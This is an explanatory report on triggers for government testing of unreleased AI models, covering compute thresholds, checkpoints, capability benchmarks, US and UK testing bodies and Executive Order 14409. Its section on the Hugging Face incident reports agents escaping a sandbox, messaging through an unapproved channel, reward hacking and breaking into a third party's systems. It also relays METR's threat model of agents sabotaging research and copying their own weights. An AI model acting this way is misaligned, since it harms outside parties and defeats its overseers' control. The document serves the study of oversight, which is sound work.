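# When should governments test an AI model? Compute thresholds, training checkpoints and capability milestones as triggers

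## Why would a government test an AI model that has not been released?

In government testing of AI models, a public body gets access to a developer's model and runs trials to find out whether it could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work in Britain. In the United States, a Commerce Department body does it. Most of the literature calls that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gave its name in November 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testers usually begin because a release is near. Release here means making the model available to anyone outside the lab, whether the general public or a few selected partners.

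A trigger is an event that obliges or invites a government to test a model, or obliges a developer to report one. Release is a convenient trigger because it has a date and the developer wants it to happen. But a lab can train a model, use it for months and never offer it to anyone. Safe Superintelligence, for example, said at its founding in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. How much this matters depends on whether a model can do harm while it is still inside the lab, which depends on what the lab has at each stage of development.

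### What exists before release

Before training a large model, the developer plans its data, design and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers usually train small versions first and extrapolate from them. At this stage, a government could not test the full model, but it could review the plan, the compute budget and the developer's forecast of the finished model's capabilities.

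The next stage is pre-training, one long run on a broad body of text and other data that gives the model its general abilities. The run gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and engineers save copies at intervals. Anyone who has one of these copies, called checkpoints, and enough computing power can run and test it. The results need careful interpretation because a model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Testers must use prompts, tools or some extra training to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation.

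Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. The developer shows it examples of good answers, and much of the rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. By this stage there is more to inspect than the weights, including the tasks, the graders, transcripts of the model's attempts and records from any monitoring systems. Labs can choose to share this material. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which the assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. One of the four, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), expects to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's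 largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but complained that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Often long before release, the lab puts the model to work on its own business. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, for example to write code or run experiments, and it has grown quickly. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI that it had raised the share of computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*. A tester who arrives at this stage can examine the working model and also its surroundings: who may use it, which monitors watch it and what staff do when a monitor raises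 an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) treats these surroundings as no less important than the model for many risks. (Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.)

Release is the last stage, if it happens at all. The system to test at that point is the final checkpoint together with its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw this version shortly before the public did.

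### METR's argument of January 2025

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit METR in January 2025, is an influential argument for testing models earlier. It argues that a powerful model can endanger the public when its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally. METR contrasted this with ordinary products. Companies crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through clinical trials before sale because these products mainly endanger their buyers. The same approach would suit AI, according to METR, if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

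Theft is one way an unreleased model could cause harm. Someone who steals the weights of a capable model can run it without any protections the developer built around the public version, and testing how the model treats customers does little to address that risk. METR adds that a developer can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak, even if training never resumes.

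METR also worried that the lab's own employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. Testing a model after staff have started using it does nothing to prevent this.

The last danger was that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might pursue aims that nobody gave it. METR thought that such an agent could sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and that some of this could happen during training, before anyone used the model. METR preferred to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers must take strong security measures long before any deployment.

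Secrecy worsens all three dangers in METR's account, because a lab that announces its models only when it releases them puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent.

METR made three recommendations. First, labs should test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and forecast what their next models will be able to do, to avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. Second, they should secure their existing weights before training more powerful models, and monitor what staff and agents do with the models. Third, they should publish how they decide to scale up, how they will disclose dangerous capabilities and how they will limit the risks of development and internal use, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers so that outsiders have some assurance that labs follow their policies. METR did not ask labs to reveal everything,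 and it accepted that keeping a model's existence or abilities quiet provides some security.

METR also acknowledged that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a developer's public interface and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. It considered such testing probably necessary and did not want labs to stop, though later uses of the argument tend to omit these points. METR objected that the earlier measures had received far less attention.

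METR addressed all this to the labs, but its argument can also support government testing. The people who would bear the harm are outside the lab and cannot see into it, and independent evaluators see only what the lab lets them see. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, but each could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. A government with the legal power to demand access would not need to bargain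 for it, though it would need to know when to use that power.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, eighteen months after METR's post, an incident at OpenAI closely matched part of the post's argument. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of several models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products, to measure the most the models could do. The agents escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had meant to keep them in, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

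The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described it as "never intended for public release". A test triggered by release would therefore never have happened for this model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part.

Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the company's own findings and traced the behaviour back to training runs in May and June. An internal team had noticed some of it in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI identified several causes. The agents had learned to cheat on tasks to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. They also kept working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models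 had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Finally, agents adopted other agents' goals without much scrutiny. Unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that fed into the prototype, which suggests that someone examining that run while it was under way could have seen the trend.

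The other report came from outside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to the summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining, based on the agents' reasoning logs, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most were not looking for the answers to their tasks, which they could already produce.

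That second account is not fully independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the investigators had planned for two days and needed six, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They said that OpenAI's redactions, apart from those they noted, removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting choices.

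The incident is strong evidence for METR's claim about misbehaviour, because a model harmed a third party before release, during the developer's own tests. Transformer described a less dramatic case, in which a second unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on a public site. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents. That count includes faked results as well as escapes, so it is a better measure of how often agents misbehave than of how much harm they do. Neither OpenAI case involved theft of weights or misuse by staff, and the argument about those two dangers still rests mainly on reasoning about motives and weak security.

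It is less clear that a government test would have helped. OpenAI had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was judging its own tools in hindsight, but if it is right, it would have been more useful for an outside examiner in June to ask whether monitoring covered the evaluations, which a test of the model's hacking ability would not have shown. The breach also happened during a test. Officials who test unreleased models with the safeguards lowered would run the same risk, and would need containment at least as good as OpenAI's.

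OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of its public product. A tester who sees only the product may therefore learn very little about the version that staff run in the lab. Apollo Research concluded that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. Apollo had an interest in that conclusion because it was then trying to become an evaluator with a permanent place inside labs, but the dates support it.

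### Reasons to wait for release

There is also a serious case for testing at release, because a model inside a lab has a limited number of users, all known to their employer, whereas a released one may have millions. Some of them will try to misuse it, and many will rely on it when they should not. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, made the related point to Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. The Hugging Face breach, though alarming, exposed limited private data and did not affect OpenAI's customers. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, disagrees, arguing that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" because a capable misaligned model will already do damage in training or internal tests. Nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes before release and how much after. METR's concession seems the safest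 reading for now, since under it earlier tests would add to release tests, not replace them.

Early models may also be too weak to be worth a government's time. Most checkpoints of most models can do less than products already on sale. METR found that even agents running on the most capable internal models of early 2026 lacked the means to make a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) highly robust, though they could plausibly start a small one. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The July incident does not settle whether early models are worth testing, because the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and so was not a weak early model. To focus testing effort, UK AISI has suggested testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether that happens in training or after deployment.

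Testing also takes time and money. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. The tests are also becoming expensive. One evaluator who had been asked for a harder hacking test put the price of a single unpublished software flaw at $50,000 to $100,000. Every additional round of testing draws on the same few experts and budgets. Starting earlier could spread out the work and relieve the rush before release, but only if the results from an earlier version still hold for the final one.

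Secrecy is the objection that labs press hardest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. To judge the risk, an assessor may need information that the lab regards as its crucial intellectual property, and this overlap is greatest during training, when the methods are newest. Evaluators also need secrecy, because, as *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out, a test loses its value if the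 developer sees the questions in advance.

Apollo Research has proposed that an independent reviewer read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. That would protect the secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer because the conclusion would be hard to check. Some labs evidently think the risk is manageable. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. This weakens the claim that outsiders can never safely see an unreleased model, but it does not show that a developer would be as willing to give a government access, or that a government could prevent leaks.

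### Six possible triggers

A government that wants to look earlier than release, or to look at a lab that releases nothing, needs some event to act on. The candidates are these:

- Release: testing begins when the developer is about to offer the model to anyone outside the lab.
- Compute: testing, or a duty to report, begins when the planned or actual training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP.
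- Checkpoint: testers examine saved copies of the model at agreed points during training.
- Capability: testing begins when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a government, or the developer's own published safety rules (its scaling policy), has named in advance.
- Internal use: testing comes before staff start to use the model for real work, or as soon as they do.
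- Schedule: testers visit the lab at fixed intervals, whatever it happens to be building, much as METR intends to repeat its 2026 assessment.

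## What sets off government testing today?

Release is still the usual trigger for government testing in the United States and Britain. No law requires developers to give CAISI or UK AISI access to a model, and both work through voluntary arrangements that centre on models nearing launch. The United States has recently added a capability threshold for hacking, but the new scheme still sets the period of access by counting back from the release date. The EU, by contrast, has given the European Commission powers to demand access.

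### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI started in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

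The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before public release, assess it after deployment and do research on it. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). CAISI focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art systems, according to Commerce Department figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The total is hard to interpret because CAISI also evaluates foreign models, many of which anyone can download, and the department did not say how long before launch each test took place. An unreleased system could have been a week or a year from launch.

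The signatories did not include Meta, which builds frontier models, or Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to launch, although Tom's Hardware described the five as every major American frontier lab. The public cannot easily check the terms. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the three new agreements.

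### UK AISI's access

UK AISI also tests with developers' consent, and it routinely gets models before their public release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He added that its relationships with developers let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Capability therefore seems to influence which models the institute chooses, though when it gets them still largely depends on the developer's launch plans.

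The institute can also lose its access easily. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and did not give it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

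The administration then dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again share models with Britain before release. UK AISI's position looks weaker than its record of tests suggests, because a foreign government interrupted its access with a request that had no legal force.

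There is no clear public example of CAISI or UK AISI testing a model long before a planned launch. The closest examples are the Commerce Department's mention of unreleased systems for CAISI and the Astra test for UK AISI. However, de Zoete's published remarks do not include the interval between the Astra test and the launch. Earlier tests may well have taken place confidentially. If so, they depended on a developer offering the model, because neither body has a standing right to ask what a lab is training.

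### Executive Order 14409

The White House changed its approach after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for security flaws. In early May 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review before release. President Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

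Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the process, consulting other offices. The process has five steps.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
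3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model "under development" meets that level.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

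The order therefore combines two triggers. The capability threshold determines which models qualify, and the release date determines when the government gets its period of access. The release that counts is the first one outside the lab, for example to a bank or a power company, which may come well before the public launch.

A model is tested against the benchmark only if its developer submits it. The order does not allow the NSA to search for candidates, demand a copy or require a lab to report that it is training one. The benchmark is also secret, although officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A lab that has not yet asked for an assessment would have to guess whether its model is likely to qualify, using its own hacking tests or the capability thresholds in its own scaling policy. A less cautious lab could decide that its model probably falls short, where a more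 cautious one could ask early and often.

The words "under development" allow a test long before launch. If the scheme had existed in the spring of 2026, OpenAI could have submitted the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, and the government would have learned that the model existed and how well it could hack. But the order would not have required OpenAI to submit it, and without a planned release there would have been no date to count the 30 days back from.

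The timing makes more sense given the order's mainly defensive purpose. Other parts create a clearing house for software vulnerabilities and direct CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders need a head start before a capability spreads, which happens at release. That reasoning does not cover a model that is stolen or escapes before release.

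The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply. The draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

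Finally, Trump ruled out using this section to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials discussed it with AI companies on 4 August. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that had met the administration, which announced no agreements afterwards.

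The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train towards the tests. There seems to be less reason to hide the procedure, including how a developer applies, how long an answer takes and whether a lab can ask about a model it will never sell.

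Commentary in The Next Web called the arrangement a de facto gate, because companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds. This view has some support from earlier in 2026, when the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Those decisions give labs with models to sell a strong commercial reason to volunteer. Labs with nothing to sell would feel much less of that pressure, so the scheme is probably weakest for the labs the government knows least about.

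Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the policy research organisation Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly less definite on the second point. It has the director decide the threshold, but developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, and the classified framework may settle who answers. Other officials also have a say in the threshold, but they all work for the same administration, so Liu's point about outside checking stands.

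If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model would pass without further testing, and the error would be hard to notice because outsiders would see neither the score nor the standard.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. The extra assessor would add time and cost, which she considers manageable because the centres already hold government contracts. Her proposal would make the verdicts more reliable but would not cover models that developers never submit.

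### Who can do the testing

CAISI, the American testing body, is small. It had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan, according to Transformer. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* left out the loan and put CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million for UK AISI.

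CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI, but according to Transformer it lacks influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but that decision resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may be a sign of CAISI's weaker role, though it may partly reflect what CAISI shares privately with the labs.

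In June 2026 the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The order came amid worries that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress asked for an explanation in August. Without the assessments, outsiders cannot tell which models CAISI has tested or how early, so they could not confirm any move towards earlier testing.

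Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

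Testing is becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not read every step the agent takes can miss a serious mistake. CAISI would have to do this slower work on more models if a compute threshold or a capability milestone also triggered tests.

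Congress has considered several remedies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, more than UK AISI appears to have. It is very unlikely to pass in this Congress because of a dispute over whether it should override state laws.

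### Proposals in Congress and the Super Intelligence Force

Even the leading proposal for compulsory testing, the American AI Security Act, would keep release as the trigger. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days, could be extended by another 30, and would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Labs could no longer decline a review, but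 they could still avoid one by never releasing the model.

The White House has taken a more cooperative approach. In late September, Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments for companies that build frontier models. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

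On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management and a senior Pentagon technology official, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). It has 120 days to send recommendations to the president. MeriTalk (2026) tied the 120 days to the task force's creation, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counted from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which would make it 12 February.

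At their first formal meeting, also on 15 October, the members made no new rules but agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and what they called "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures.

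That last task could matter more for unreleased models than anything in the June order. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, and Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. An incident report can concern any model, including one the lab never intends to release, and officials could use it as grounds for a closer look. But the report would come only after something had gone wrong, and only if the lab noticed the incident and admitted it. As of mid-November, the task force had not published any recommendations, and nobody had announced that a report would lead to a test.

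## Can a compute threshold tell a government when to test?

A compute threshold depends on how a model is trained, not on whether anyone sells it, so it could apply to a lab much earlier than the release-based schemes in Washington and London. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its most advanced class, while American rules and bills have mostly used 10^26.

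### Why regulators like compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for months and has to be planned and paid for in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts this as an advantage of compute thresholds, along with several others. Developers know the figure before deployment, and outsiders can check it against hardware records without seeing proprietary information. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms. The study concludes that compute is the best measure available before deployment.

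Compute must also be a reasonable guide to what the model can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) grow together. Before training the largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta's engineers trained small models on budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and used the results to choose the size of the full one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they also used these experiments to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and that the forecast was only slightly too low. A developer that does this work could give a government a compute figure and a rough performance forecast before the main run starts.

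Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well but individual tasks poorly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as with a car that either crashes or does not. This is a problem for a government that wants to know about one dangerous skill, such as helping to make a weapon. The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", which leaves the judgement about danger to the later test.

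### How to count training compute

The hardware method multiplies what the chips could do by how long and how fully they worked:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

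The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

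Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

At 6 × 405 × 10^9 operations per token, the model passed the EU figure of 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through pre-training.

The hardware figures support this estimate. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or about 40% of its peak. Running without interruption at that rate, the cluster would do 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, pass 10^25 after about 18 days and finish after 67. In practice, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, which at the same speed comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.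 The chip-hours may include time lost to interruptions, which would explain some of the gap. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the extra computation that very long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Every estimate puts Llama at around four times the EU threshold, so the differences between them do not affect whether it is covered. But the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which would matter for a model close to a threshold. For the same run, one could give 7 × 10^24, below the EU figure, and the other 1.4 × 10^25, above it.

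The model formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active ones. One model in its comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the correct total is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

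The hardware method also shows how quickly a large cluster can reach a threshold. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, close to an H100's, and gets one-third utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 2.9 × 10^24 per day

The run would pass 10^25 operations in about 3.5 days and 10^26 in about 35. Reaching those thresholds would take about 6 and 58 days at 20% utilisation, or about 2 and 19 days at 60%. xAI had a cluster of this size in July 2024, and its competitors have since built larger ones.

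Large training runs usually last two to four months. On such a cluster, a rule that required testing as soon as a model crossed 10^25 would therefore bring in testers during the first week of training. Even at 10^26, much of the run might remain, followed by post-training. The threshold can identify which model to test, but a government would have to choose the test date separately. It has time to do so because the developer can calculate before the run starts whether the model will cross the threshold.

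### What belongs in the total

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but there is no agreed standard, so regulators have to decide what else to count. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, including post-training, but not failed runs or experiments. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports. A lab could therefore keep an enormous cluster busy without any single model crossing the threshold.

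Synthetic data, training material that another model produced, is a harder case. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because a developer can reuse it for other models and it is hard to trace, but the EU's text lists it among the activities that count. Mergers are also difficult. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, so the result would stay at 10^25. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone has done so.

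Some of the most useful training adds little to a model's total compute. When the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B, it trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same questions. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the underlying model, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should not normally have to track such small amounts in detail, but warn that low-compute techniques of this kind can greatly improve a specific skill.

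One proposal is for developers to report both the hardware estimate and the model estimate, so that regulators can check a declared figure. A gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a false report. A careful liar could make the two estimates agree, so regulators might also need records from cloud companies. Comparing the estimates would not reveal training runs that nobody declared.

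### Compute thresholds in the United States

American governments have attached very different duties to the same threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model above the threshold, and to share the results of their own safety tests. Crossing the threshold did not trigger a government test, but the reports would have told officials about large models that developers never intended to sell. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

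In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10^26 as the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule. A model above the threshold became a "controlled model", and the rule restricted where its weights could go but involved no testing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

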